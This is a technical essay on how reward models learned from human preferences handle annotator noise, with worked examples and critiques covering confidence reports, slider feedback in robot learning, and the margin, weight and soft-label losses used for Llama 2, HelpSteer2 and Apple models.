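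Asking for one answer instead of 500 greatly reduces the number of questions, but the answer still gives only the product of the choice scale and the preference weights, not each factor separately. Kettlewell and colleagues face this problem with economic surveys that ask people how likely they would be to buy each item. The researchers have to fix either the scale of a person's choices or the preference weights by convention.

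To learn βΔ, we also need the question to be about the probability that the annotator would *choose* an answer, which can differ from how sure they are of it. If an annotator is 60% sure of an answer but always picks it, the report has log-odds of 0.4, while the choice has infinite log-odds.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use yet another probability in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think the first response better. This gives the label a precise meaning, which most guidelines don't, but the 75% combines noise in people's judgements with real differences in taste. And because the label is defined as a probability, we can't use it to separate β from the reward gap, however faithfully annotators apply it.

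Liu and colleagues assume that the labels are right on average, even if individual annotators are not accurate. They compare this with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. Accuracy on average is enough for estimating a probability but not for estimating log-odds. If one annotator says 50% and another says 96%, the average is 73%, which has log-odds of 1, but the average of their separate log-odds is 1.6. Converting each report into a reward gap before averaging would therefore overestimate βΔ by more than half.

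Reports near 0% or 100% are especially hard to use. Liu and Okatani treat "very confident" as a 100% chance of making the same choice again. Converting that into log-odds would make the reward gap infinite or the noise zero. People also round their answers, and a little rounding matters a lot here because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Kettlewell and colleagues therefore treat stated probabilities as scattered around the person's true choice probability, and estimate how wide the scatter is.

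Averaging many reports reduces random error but doesn't remove a steady bias. Suppose that when Ben reports 90% confidence in an option, he picks it only 75% of the time. His reported odds are 9 to 1 and his actual odds are 3 to 1, so his reported log-odds are twice what they should be. If the same doubling holds across the scale, we can correct all his reports by halving their log-odds. A report of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes 2 to 1, or 67%.

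Observed choices make this correction possible. Without them, Ben's exaggeration would be a third factor multiplied with β and Δ, and we couldn't detect it from his reports. We need new choices, because the choice he made alongside the report always agrees with it. So we have to show him the pair again, preferably after he has forgotten it.

Asking Ben again about every pair would defeat the purpose, so in practice we would probably group all the pairs to which he gave the same answer. Grouping can also mislead us. If he is almost perfectly consistent on half of the pairs he rated 90% and guessing on the other half, the group average is about 75%, which is wrong for every pair. Even if Ben is perfectly calibrated, we can learn only the product βΔ from his reports.

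To find β, we need a confidence report and a strength report that measure different things. If Anna accurately says that she would choose the first answer 88% of the time, and that the difference is worth £1 to her, her β is 2 per pound. This works only if she doesn't arrive at the £1 by asking herself how sure she is. If she instead converts her confidence into money at 50p per unit of log-odds, we will calculate a β of 2 per pound on every pair, including the ones where her judgement is much noisier.

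### When known margins fix the scale

Theorem 4.1 of Khorasani and colleagues gives an exact condition under which the scores and margins of several comparisons determine both β and the reward gaps. The comparisons are between responses to one prompt and share a single β. In the paper's notation, the noise scale is q = 1/β. Each comparison has a known margin m, in units of reward, placed inside the noise scaling, so a comparison with reward gap Δ has the score β(Δ − m).

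They do, unless we can attach a number to each response so that every margin equals the difference between two of those numbers.

Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with margins of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C. The margin for A over C is either 2 or 3. The table shows the scores under two explanations with different noise levels.

| Rewards of A, B and C | β | Score, A over B | Score, B over C | Score, A over C, if its margin is 2 | Score, A over C, if its margin is 3 |
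|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

With a margin of 2, the explanations give identical scores, so the scale remains undetermined. All three margins are differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0, assigned to A, B and C, so we can change the rewards to offset them. To make the noise a times as large, we multiply every reward by a and add (1 − a) times the assigned number. Each Δ − m then becomes a(Δ − m), and dividing β by a restores the old score. In the table, a is 2, so the new rewards are 2 × (4, 2, 0) − (2, 1, 0) = (6, 3, 0).

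With a margin of 3, no such numbers exist, because differences of 1 and 1 force the third difference to be 2. But A's reward lead over B plus B's lead over C must still equal A's lead over C. So if we add the first two scores and subtract the third, the rewards cancel, leaving β × (3 − 1 − 1) = β. The scores in the table give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the first explanation and 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the second, which are the correct values of β.

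The general proof reverses the hiding trick. Suppose two explanations with different noise levels gave the same scores, and the noise in the second was a times the noise in the first. Subtracting a times each reward in the first explanation from the corresponding reward in the second, then dividing by 1 − a, gives numbers whose differences reproduce every margin. So if no such numbers exist, no explanation with a different noise level can give the same scores.

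Margins can fix the scale even when they are all equal. Three margins of 1 do so because two of them add up to 2, while the third is only 1. We would expect equal margins if all three pairs got the same label and that label's threshold stayed fixed. If each margin instead equalled the true reward gap, the margins would add up exactly and every score would be zero at any β.

This also covers Anna's case, where her choice has a margin of 0 and her "clearly better" has a margin of t. If we know t, two scores for the same pair are enough to find β, because they differ by βt.

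A single comparison between two different responses can't fix the noise level. It gives one equation, β(Δ − m) = score, with two unknowns, β and Δ, and we can always write the margin as a difference between two response offsets, m for one and 0 for the other. If the margin is outside the noise scaling, so that βΔ − m = score, no number of comparisons is enough. Adding the known margin back to each score gives only the product βΔ, which we can't separate into β and Δ.

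Even when the condition holds, small errors in the scores may change the estimate of β a lot. If the margin for A over C were 2.1, we would find β by dividing the same combination of scores by 0.1, so an error of 0.05 in one score would shift the estimate by 0.5. With a margin of 3, the same error would shift it by only 0.05.

More importantly, the theorem assumes the scores are known, but annotators give only labels. We know that Anna's score for "clearly better" is 0 only because we asked her many times and she said it half the time. We can infer very little about the score from a single label. The theorem also assumes the margins are known in units of reward, whereas Khorasani and colleagues by default set them at equal steps of 1, 2 and 3. If the real thresholds are spaced differently, the formula will return the wrong β.

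The usual datasets don't have the right structure either. Khorasani and colleagues checked the versions of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 that they trained on, after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, no prompt meets the condition. Of its 6,765 prompts, 6,764 have only one distinct pair of responses, and the other has two pairs with no response in common. In HelpSteer3, 644 of the 22,756 prompts have more than one pair, and 12 meet the condition. (These counts leave out one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.) Having more annotators judge the same pair doesn't help unless their answers bring in a different margin.

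They therefore train one small network on data from all prompts to predict the noise from a prompt's features, rather than estimating it separately for each prompt. They warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors in their own models as well as uncertainty in the annotations.

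## What does a robot learn from a slider answer?

With labelled steps, each label has its own unknown threshold. A slider could replace those thresholds with a single number if people move it in proportion to the reward gap. Wilde and colleagues assumed this when designing the learning method for their drink-serving robot.

### From reward gap to slider position

The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the robot's speed, the drink it brings and whether it hits a pan on the way. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the person's weights. The reward gap Δ between two paths is the weighted sum of the differences in their features.

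Because a slider has ends, the model needs a rule for when people reach them. Let G be the largest reward gap between any two paths the robot could show. A person moves the slider all the way once the gap reaches a certain share of G, called the saturation parameter and written a. It is above 0 and at most 1. For smaller gaps, the position x is proportional to the gap:

x = Δ / (aG).

Suppose G is 10. Someone with a = 1 sets the slider to 0.5 for a gap of 5, and moves it to the end only when comparing the best path with the worst. Someone with a = 0.5 moves it to the end for any gap of 5 or more.

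The model then adds a placement error to x and rounds the result to the nearest step. The error is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. With steps of 1 instead of 0.1, the only possible answers are −1, 0 and 1, so the same model also describes the three-way choice, where 0 means "About Equal".

### Why a choice leaves half the space and a slider answer leaves a plane

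Suppose the robot is bringing Maya a drink, and only the drink (orange juice or water) and the robot's speed (fast or slow) can vary. Her reward has one weight for juice and one for speed. The robot shows her one option where it brings juice slowly and another where it brings water fast.

If Maya simply chooses the slow juice and never makes mistakes, her weight for juice must be at least as large as her weight for speed. On a graph with one weight on each axis, this rules out the half where the weight for speed is larger. The other half remains, including juice and speed weights of 9 and 6, 9 and 1, and 9 and −20.

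If she moves the slider to 0.3 instead, the juice weight must exceed the speed weight by exactly 0.3 × aG. For any given value of aG, only a line of possible weights remains. With three weights, a slider answer leaves a plane, whereas a plain choice leaves half of the three-dimensional space. A slider at its end gives less information because the gap could be aG or anything larger, which again leaves a half-space, though a smaller one than after a plain choice.

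The robot starts without a value for aG, but further answers help. Suppose Maya compares juice with water at the same speed and moves the slider to 0.9. Her juice weight is then 0.9 × aG, which makes her speed weight 0.6 × aG. Her largest gap, G, is between fast juice and slow water. It equals the sum of the two weights, 1.5 × aG, so a must be two-thirds. From two error-free answers, the robot can therefore infer that juice matters one and a half times as much to her as speed, and that she reaches the end of the slider at two-thirds of her largest gap.

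As with labelled steps, the answers don't determine the reward scale. Weights of 9 and 6 fit if aG is 10, and weights of 90 and 60 fit if aG is 100.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst error the robot could make is never larger with slider answers than with choices between the same pairs, because any weights that fit the slider answers also fit the choices. With placement error, the robot can't rule out weights just off the plane, so the proof no longer applies. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis of Bıyık (2022), one of the method's designers, extends the slider model to rewards that aren't weighted sums. For these rewards, a slider answer still gives an equation, but the weights that satisfy it may form a curved surface.

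### The placement error was an assumption

The method infers the weights and the saturation parameter. It starts with a probability distribution over both, updates the distribution after each answer, and uses its average as the estimate. It does not infer s, which Wilde and colleagues set to 0.1 in their main simulations and to 0.35 for every participant in their user studies.

Those values imply very different error rates. If Maya's error-free position for a pair is 0.3, she would almost never put the slider on the wrong side of the middle with s at 0.1, but would do so about 16% of the time with s at 0.35.

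The researchers chose 0.35 after a pilot with three people, each of whom answered 20 slider questions and 10 three-way choices. For each value of s from 0.05 to 1, in steps of 0.05, they fitted a model to 10 slider answers and 10 choices per person, then checked how well it predicted the remaining 10 slider answers. The value 0.35 predicted them best. The studies used this value for everybody and did not estimate how noisy each participant was.

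Fixing s also makes a person's assumed noise depend on how they use the scale. Placement error is in slider units, so in units of reward it is s × aG. Suppose Maya and Tom have the same rewards, with G equal to 10, but Maya's a is 1 and Tom's is 0.5. With s at 0.35, the model assigns Maya an error of 3.5 units of reward and Tom an error of 1.75. It treats Tom as twice as precise only because he moves to the ends of the slider sooner. If his error were really 3.5 too, his placement error on the slider would be 0.7, and the robot would give his answers too much weight.

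In principle, we could estimate s for each person. With enough answers away from the ends of the slider, we could fit the positions to the features and measure how far the answers scatter around the fit. Wilde and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning s during the interaction. Ten answers would not be enough to estimate it well, though, because the robot in their user studies had to learn eight weights as well as the saturation parameter.

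The scatter would also include errors in the model, not just people's inconsistency. People might care about features the robot doesn't measure, or their rewards might not be weighted sums. The researchers mention both possibilities and take the high value of s as a sign that their model may be inaccurate. Showing people some pairs twice would help separate inconsistency from model error, because a missing feature affects both answers in the same way, while a slip of the hand does not. Even then, we would know the noise only relative to aG, not in units of reward.

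### Simulated drivers

In the main simulations, artificial people judged the paths of a simulated car described by ten features. The researchers drew 71 sets of weights and combined each with four saturation values, which gave 284 runs per method. They compared the slider with the three-way choice under three ways of selecting questions:

- Information gain selects the pair whose answer should narrow down the weights most, while favouring questions that are easy to answer.
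- Maximum regret selects two paths that are each best under some plausible weights, where confusing one set of weights with the other would be costly.
- Random selection ignores the earlier answers.

Alignment, the main measure, is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. It equals 1 when the learned weights are in the right proportions. Relative reward is the true reward of the path the robot would pick, as a share of the true reward of the best available path. The table gives both after 20 questions.

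| Question selection | Alignment, three-way choice | Alignment, slider | Relative reward, three-way choice | Relative reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | .77 | .86 | .97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | .67 | .76 | .97 | 1.00 |
| Random | .64 | .75 | .94 | .97 |

The slider did better in every comparison. An appendix gives slightly different alignments, rising from .79 to .90, from .67 to .75, and from .63 to .77. Neither measure depends on the scale of the learned weights.

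The simulated people also behaved exactly as the learning method assumed, including in their errors when placing the slider, so the simulations show how useful a slider answer is if the model is right. The three-way choice was also rather coarse. Rounding to steps of 1 means that "About Equal" covers every position between −0.5 and 0.5, so a simulated person with a = 1 gives that answer for most gaps smaller than half the largest one. Real people would probably choose it less often. Still, the researchers report that forcing a choice between the two paths did slightly worse than the three-way choice.

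They repeated the driving simulation with s at 0.3, which is closer to the value they used for real people. Learning was worse with both formats, and the slider still did better on alignment and relative reward. But the formats differed very little on a third measure, how well the learned model predicted answers to new questions.

### Two studies with real people

The true weights of real people are unknown, so the user studies relied mainly on that third measure. Online participants trained the robot to serve a drink the way they liked. They answered 10 questions for each method, and after each set they watched the path the robot had selected as best for them and rated how well it fitted their preferences from 1 to 5. They also answered 10 random slider questions that the researchers kept for validation. The scores in the table are log-likelihoods of those 10 answers, where values closer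 to zero are better.

| Study | Method | Validation score | Rating of the final path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 people | Three-way choice, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| First, 18 people | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First, 18 people | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second, 14 people | Three-way choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Second, 14 people | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

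The slider's advantage in the validation scores was large and statistically significant in both studies, but the scores themselves are unimpressive. If they are natural logarithms, a model that gave all 21 slider positions the same probability would score about −30. The best slider-trained models barely beat that, and the choice-trained models did much worse. This fits the researchers' suspicion that their model of slider use may be inaccurate.

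The validation questions also favoured the slider. If someone habitually drags it to the ends, ten slider answers reveal that habit more clearly than ten three-way choices do. The slider-trained model could therefore predict further slider answers better without being any more accurate about which paths the person likes. The high-noise driving simulation makes this more plausible. The slider had almost no advantage in prediction there, so its large advantage with real people may come partly from habits that the simulated people lacked, although the task was also different.

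Wilde and colleagues recognised the problem and checked the first study by training each model on only seven answers and testing it on three slider answers and three three-way choices. Both slider methods still beat the three-way choice (p < 0.05). This is somewhat reassuring, but half of the new test was still slider answers, which could have produced most of the difference. A test on the choices alone would have been more convincing.

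The participants' ratings of the final paths did not differ significantly between the slider and the three-way choice. With random questions, the three-way choice scored slightly higher. The researchers suggest that ten questions were enough to find a good path with either format, while the validation score also tests whether the robot can compare mediocre paths. That seems reasonable, since the relative rewards in the simulations were close to 1. Even so, the slider has no demonstrated benefit that its users could notice, and it scored lower for ease (3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two studies, against 4.5 and 4.6 for the three-way choice).

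Before they started, participants also filled in a form about their preferences on each of five factors, which the researchers included to encourage consistent answers. The pilot used the same procedure, so the 0.35 may understate the noise in answers from people who don't fill in such a form first.

### Labels and ratings for single movements

Other robotics researchers ask people to grade one movement at a time. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) had a robot ask an expert for ratings as it learned to grasp objects. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible rewards for each movement and doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. Bıyık objects that people find it hard to assign actual reward values, and prefers comparisons, sometimes with a few labels.

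Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, tried that combination on three people walking in a powered exoskeleton. Each person tried 40 gaits and labelled each one "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". They could also say whether they preferred a gait to the one before. The labels had fairly concrete definitions. "Good", for instance, meant the person would be willing to keep walking that way for a long time.

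The model has one noise level for labels, another for comparisons, and thresholds between the labels. Since the labels and comparisons depend on the same underlying rewards, the distance between two thresholds could serve as a unit for both noise levels. Li and colleagues mention that they could have estimated the noise and the thresholds during learning, but this can take a great deal of computation, so they fixed them all in advance.

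The researchers expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because labelling consistently means remembering every earlier gait, while a comparison involves only the last two. Their simulations used noise levels of 0.1 to 0.3 for labels and 0.02 to 0.06 for comparisons. In the real trials, most predicted labels were within one category of the person's own label. With only four categories, this is a lenient test, especially as the researchers avoided gaits they expected to be "very bad". They name the high noise in people's labels as a limitation, suspect that it depends partly on experience and on the order of the gaits, and propose a separate study to measure it.

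Reference examples may help people score consistently over time. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows the new movement next to four that the user has already scored, along with their scores. Users can revise the old scores or skip a movement they find difficult to score. However, the software picks two of the four examples because it predicts that they are about as good as the new movement, so a user who copies their scores would be confirming that prediction.

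A more concrete question can also make different people's answers more alike. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compares ratings of a robot's performance with reports of how much of the task it has completed. The standard deviation was 28.3 for ratings and 15.6 for progress reports on failed attempts, and 22.5 and 16.1 on imperfect attempts. But progress reports showed whether the robot had finished, while ratings reflected how well it had performed, so a robot that finishes clumsily may deserve full marks for progress and a low rating. The smaller spread also shows that people agree with each other more, but does not show that each person answers consistently.

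### Estimating noise for each user

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β requires a known calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues, who used such a reward, mention that one could also fit β to answers about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible reward functions. With plain choices, though, the result would depend on the reward scale the analyst assumed.

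The same calibration would work well for a slider. If Maya applied a known scoring rule in points, we could see how many points it takes to move her slider to the end and how much her answers scatter around the expected positions. Multiplying the two would give her noise in points. If Tom used the ends more freely, we would see that in his calibration and not mistake the habit for precision.

*Towards Uncertainty Unification* (2025) comes closer than the slider and exoskeleton studies to modelling noise as something that differs between people. Its method builds people's uncertainty about their preferences into a Gaussian-process reward model and calibrates that uncertainty for each user. This should help when one user is more hesitant than another, but it doesn't by itself show whether a user is uncertain because their judgement is noisy or because the options are close in value.

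### How widely human ratings spread

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate short clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. Participants chose how many rating levels to use and could add more as they went, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had rated 0. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some gave certain ratings to only one clip.

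People often gave different ratings to clips that had similar returns, meaning similar total scores under the simulator's built-in reward. A simulated rater, who sorts clips by return, would usually have given them the same rating. It would be easy to interpret this spread as noise, but there are other explanations:

- The built-in reward may leave out things people care about. The instructions for the arm favoured slow, controlled movement, and raters may have given this more weight than the simulator did.
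- Someone who uses 12 levels will separate clips that someone with 4 levels would group together, even if both are perfectly consistent.
- A rater's standards may shift during the session, as Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss how people recalibrate over time.

Asking people to rate some clips again would help separate these explanations. If a difference between two clips persists, it probably reflects taste. If a rater's scores for all clips drift in the same direction, their standards have probably changed.

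Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. Their method takes one clip from each rating level and trains the reward model to rank the clips in the same order. They show that it can tolerate noisy ratings as long as better clips receive higher ratings on average. With human ratings, the hopper trained this way reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an earlier method that sets fixed boundaries between rating levels. Simulated ratings produced only slightly better results than human ones. The order of the ratings was therefore enough to train these robots fairly well, although it doesn't directly measure how far apart two clips are or how noisy the rater is.

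## What do margins, weights and soft labels assume about noise?

Kharyal and colleagues used only the order of people's ratings, but language-model developers have often tried to use the strength of a preference as well. They choose a number for each strength label by hand and build it into the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Each way of using these numbers makes a different assumption about annotators' mistakes.

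Let d be the learned gap, the reward model's current score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The plain Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(d), is close to zero when d is large and keeps growing as d becomes more negative. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from d. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a weight. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, turned each label into a target probability, known as a soft label.

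| Method | Loss for one pair | Numbers, from the strongest label to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | None |
| Margin (Llama 2) | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 or m = 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Weight (HelpSteer2-Preference) | −w log σ(d) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label (Apple) | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

### One pair under each loss

Suppose an annotator gave a pair the strongest label, and the reward model already ranks the two responses correctly, with a learned gap of 1. The gradient measures how hard the next training step will push the gap.

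- With the plain loss, the push is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27.
- With a margin of 3, it is 1 − σ(1 − 3) = 0.88.
- With a weight of 3, it is 3 × 0.27 = 0.81.
- With a soft label of 0.95, it is 0.95 − σ(1) = 0.22.

The margin and the weight differ a lot at other gaps, though they look almost interchangeable at this one. In the table, a positive number widens the gap and a negative one shrinks it.

| Learned gap | Plain | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 | Soft label 0.65 |
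|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

A weight changes the gradient most when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. A margin hardly changes the gradient in that case, but it keeps the gradient large long after the model ranks the pair correctly. With a margin of 3, the gradient at a reward gap of 3 is as large as it would be at a gap of 0 without a margin.

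Wang and colleagues see this as a fault. When the model ranks a "much better" pair correctly with a gap of 1 and the margin is 3, the loss is 2.13, the same as for a "slightly better" pair with a margin of 1 that the model gets wrong by 1. They warn that such a high loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. But the training update from that pair still widens the gap in the right direction, so any harm would have to come through other pairs that the same network scores. And if "much better" really means a gap of at least 3, a gap of 1 is wrong even though the order is right, so whether the high loss is a fault depends on whether we trust the margin as a measurement.

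The soft label is the only one of these losses with a finite best gap for a single pair. Its push is p − σ(d), which is zero when the model's probability equals the target. A target of 0.95 gives a best gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the other targets give 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Training therefore shrinks a gap of 1 on a pair with the weakest label, even though the model has ranked the pair correctly.

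With the other losses, a wider gap always lowers the loss on that pair. In practice, the gap stops growing because widening it further would raise the loss on other pairs, or because training ends. Touvron and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained these reward models for one pass through the data because they found that longer training led to overfitting. So a learned gap of 4 may partly reflect when the researchers stopped training.

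### How many votes is a label worth?

Wang and colleagues note that a weight works like repeated sampling. A pair with a weight of 3 adds as much to the loss as three copies with a weight of 1, so one annotator who says "much better" counts as much as three who say "slightly better".

This is an assumption about noise. If β is 1 and the true gap is 1, one annotator picks the worse response 27% of the time, but three independent annotators all pick it only 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues defend the weights similarly, arguing that annotators make more mistakes when a preference is slight. That is plausible on average, but if the annotator with the medicine pair guesses which dose is safe and calls that answer "much better", the guess counts three times as much as the easy decision about a spelling mistake.

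Weights do not set a unit for the rewards, because tripling every weight triples the whole loss without changing which rewards fit best. Tripling every margin does change which rewards fit best.

The losses also handle disagreement differently. Suppose four annotators judge the same pair, and three prefer response A with the strongest label while one prefers B. The table gives the best gap for a model that can fit this pair on its own. The margins and weights are both 3 for the strongest label and 1 for "slightly better", and the soft labels are 0.95 and 0.75.

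| Loss | Best gap if the dissenter uses the strongest label | Best gap if the dissenter says "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Margin | 3.70 | 3.71 |
| Weight | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Soft label | 0.97 | 1.24 |

The plain loss gives a reward gap of ln 3 = 1.10, which matches the three-to-one vote. Its estimate of how noisy the choices are comes from how often annotators disagree. Weighting the votes by strength changes the gap only if the labels differ in strength. If a strong vote weighs three times as much as a slight one, three strong votes against one slight vote count as nine to one, and the gap doubles to ln 9 = 2.20.

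The margin has a much larger effect. A gap of 3.70 would normally mean that 98% of annotators prefer A, but only 75% did. After training with margins, the learned gap is no longer the log-odds of a choice, even when we know the choice frequencies exactly.

The soft label errs slightly in the other direction when all four labels are strong. It predicts that 72.5% will choose A, because it counts the disagreement twice, once in the votes and again in the targets. The soft label is more useful when there is only one vote, because the plain loss would then push the gap up without limit, as if the annotator could not be wrong.

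Real datasets often have only one label per pair. Wang and colleagues collected several labels for each pair but merged them before training. With one label per pair, the training data contain disagreement only where annotators labeled similar pairs differently.

### The noise level in a soft label

Unlike margins and weights, soft labels specify how often annotators would make the opposite choice. A target of 0.95 means they would do so 5% of the time, and a target of 0.65 means 35%. Like any choice probability, a target determines only the product βΔ.

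Apple describes the targets as a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses before training. Its only stated aim is that a stronger label should have a higher probability. The same four numbers apply to every annotator and every prompt. If Ben calls nearly everything "significantly better" and Anna saves that label for obvious cases, the label gets a target of 0.95 from either of them.

Apple's 0.75 for "slightly better" happens to match the definition Liu and colleagues suggested giving to annotators, under which 75% of the population would prefer the first response. If annotators had that definition and their answers were right on average, the soft-label loss would have a sound basis, but we can't infer from the number alone what annotators meant by "slightly better".

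We could check the targets by asking a second annotator about each pair. If the targets were correct, the second annotator would disagree with 5% of the strongest labels and 35% of the weakest. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), reports that graders' preferences differ on about 20–30% of the preference data. This is mildly encouraging because it falls within the range the targets imply. But the later data may differ from the earlier data, and an overall rate doesn't show whether the target for each label is right, since a target of 0.75 for every label would fit it just as well.

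### The missing share in the margin formula

The margin loss has the form of a negative log probability, but the probabilities of the two possible choices do not sum to 1. Suppose two responses have equal scores and the margin is 1. The formula gives each response a probability of σ(0 − 1) = 0.27 of being chosen. The total is 0.54, although the annotator had to choose one of them.

With β = 1 and thresholds at 1 and −1, Rao and Kupper's 1967 model gives the same two probabilities and assigns the missing 0.46 to a third answer, "no preference". A margin is therefore a threshold in a model that allows ties. A margin of 1 would make sense if annotators declared a tie on 46% of equally good pairs.

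Llama 2's annotators could not declare a tie. The nearest label was "negligibly better/ unsure", which has a margin of 0. The probabilities of preferring each response add up to 1 only at that margin.

Ties may have been removed before training. The formula would still need to be corrected to give the probability of each choice among the untied pairs. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 1, the two choices have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.12, so the first response should win 0.50/0.62 = 81% of the untied comparisons. The margin loss uses 0.50 instead, so it scores the model's prediction as much worse than it is.

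With all four Llama 2 labels, the total is too large instead of too small. For two equally good responses and margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of the four labels in both directions add up to 1.87. This is because σ(d − m) in the ordered-response model is the probability of reporting *at least* the strength of the label with margin m. Someone who says "significantly better" has also passed the thresholds for the three weaker labels, so the sum counts that answer four times.

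Ordinal regression gets the probability of exactly "slightly better" by subtracting the probability of "better" or stronger from the probability of "slightly better" or stronger. If those two labels start at gaps of 1 and 2, the gap that best fits a "slightly better" pair is 1.5. The margin loss does not do this subtraction, so it treats the label only as evidence that the gap is large enough and sets no upper limit on it.

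Afsharrad and colleagues object more broadly that margins, weights and soft labels all lack a mathematical model of how people assign labels. This seems true of how developers chose them, but we can still work out what each loss would require. Margins need thresholds and a place for ties, weights need labels worth several independent votes, and soft labels need accurate choice probabilities. Annotators might meet one of these requirements but not the others.

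### What happened when Llama 2 changed the margins

Touvron and colleagues trained helpfulness reward models with no margin, with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and with large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators on Meta's helpfulness test set.

| Annotator's label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly better" | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
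| "Better" | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| "Slightly better" | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| "Negligibly better/ unsure" | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The biggest improvement was on the pairs with the strongest label, as we would expect, since the loss pushes hardest on those. The large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the weakest label. Touvron and colleagues report no error bars. If each of the 14 weekly batches of data supplied 1,000 test comparisons, an overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a difference of 0.5 is not much to go on. (Testing the models on the same pairs may make the comparison somewhat more precise than that.)

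The two sets of margins also correspond to different noise levels. The large margins are three times the small ones, and

σ(d − 3) = σ(3(d/3 − 1)).

If we measure rewards in units three times as big, the margin of 3 becomes a margin of 1, and β becomes 3. Since the reward model's scores can be rescaled during training, choosing the large margins amounts to keeping the small ones and assuming a third as much noise. Overall accuracy was 63.0% under one assumption and 62.9% under the other, which is almost no evidence about which is closer to the truth. This is expected, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

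The margins had a clearer effect on the scores. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores on the test set and found that margins pushed them towards two extremes, and that larger margins split them more strongly. A change of unit would stretch the plot without changing its shape, so the margins did more than rescale the rewards. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms that use these scores can be sensitive to such a shift, and recommend work on calibration.

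In a separate check, they asked people to rate the quality of single answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' average scores tracked those ratings well. So the scores could still be useful for judging answers one at a time. But an average that rises with quality does not show that a score difference of 4 means twice as much as a difference of 2.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling", with no figures. One possible explanation is that, if β is steady, plain choices already show the relative sizes of reward gaps, so strength labels add less as the number of choices grows. Another is that fewer pairs had strong labels. As the chat models improved during the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better/ unsure" labels rose sharply. Those pairs have a margin of 0, which makes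 the margin loss the same as the plain loss. If that share also rose during the Llama 3 project, the margin would have affected a shrinking part of the data.

Llama 3's developers dropped the margin but still filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model, which has the same effect as giving those pairs a weight of 0.

### Comparisons between the losses

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same 6,766 training pairs. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should give the better of two responses a higher score. They also tried starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They then used each loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and tested the resulting chatbots on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult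 prompts.

| Loss | RewardBench, new reward model | RewardBench, starting from the ratings model | Arena Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The weighted loss came first in each column. They conclude that it makes the most effective use of the strength labels.

In both RewardBench columns, though, the weighted loss leads the plain loss by only about one point. Each loss was tried with three learning rates and up to four saved versions of the model per run, and only the version with the best RewardBench score was reported. Choosing the version on the test itself inflates all the scores and makes small differences less reliable. On Arena Hard, the 95% intervals extend nearly three points either way, so the losses were effectively tied.

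Although the plain and margin losses scored equally overall, the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8.

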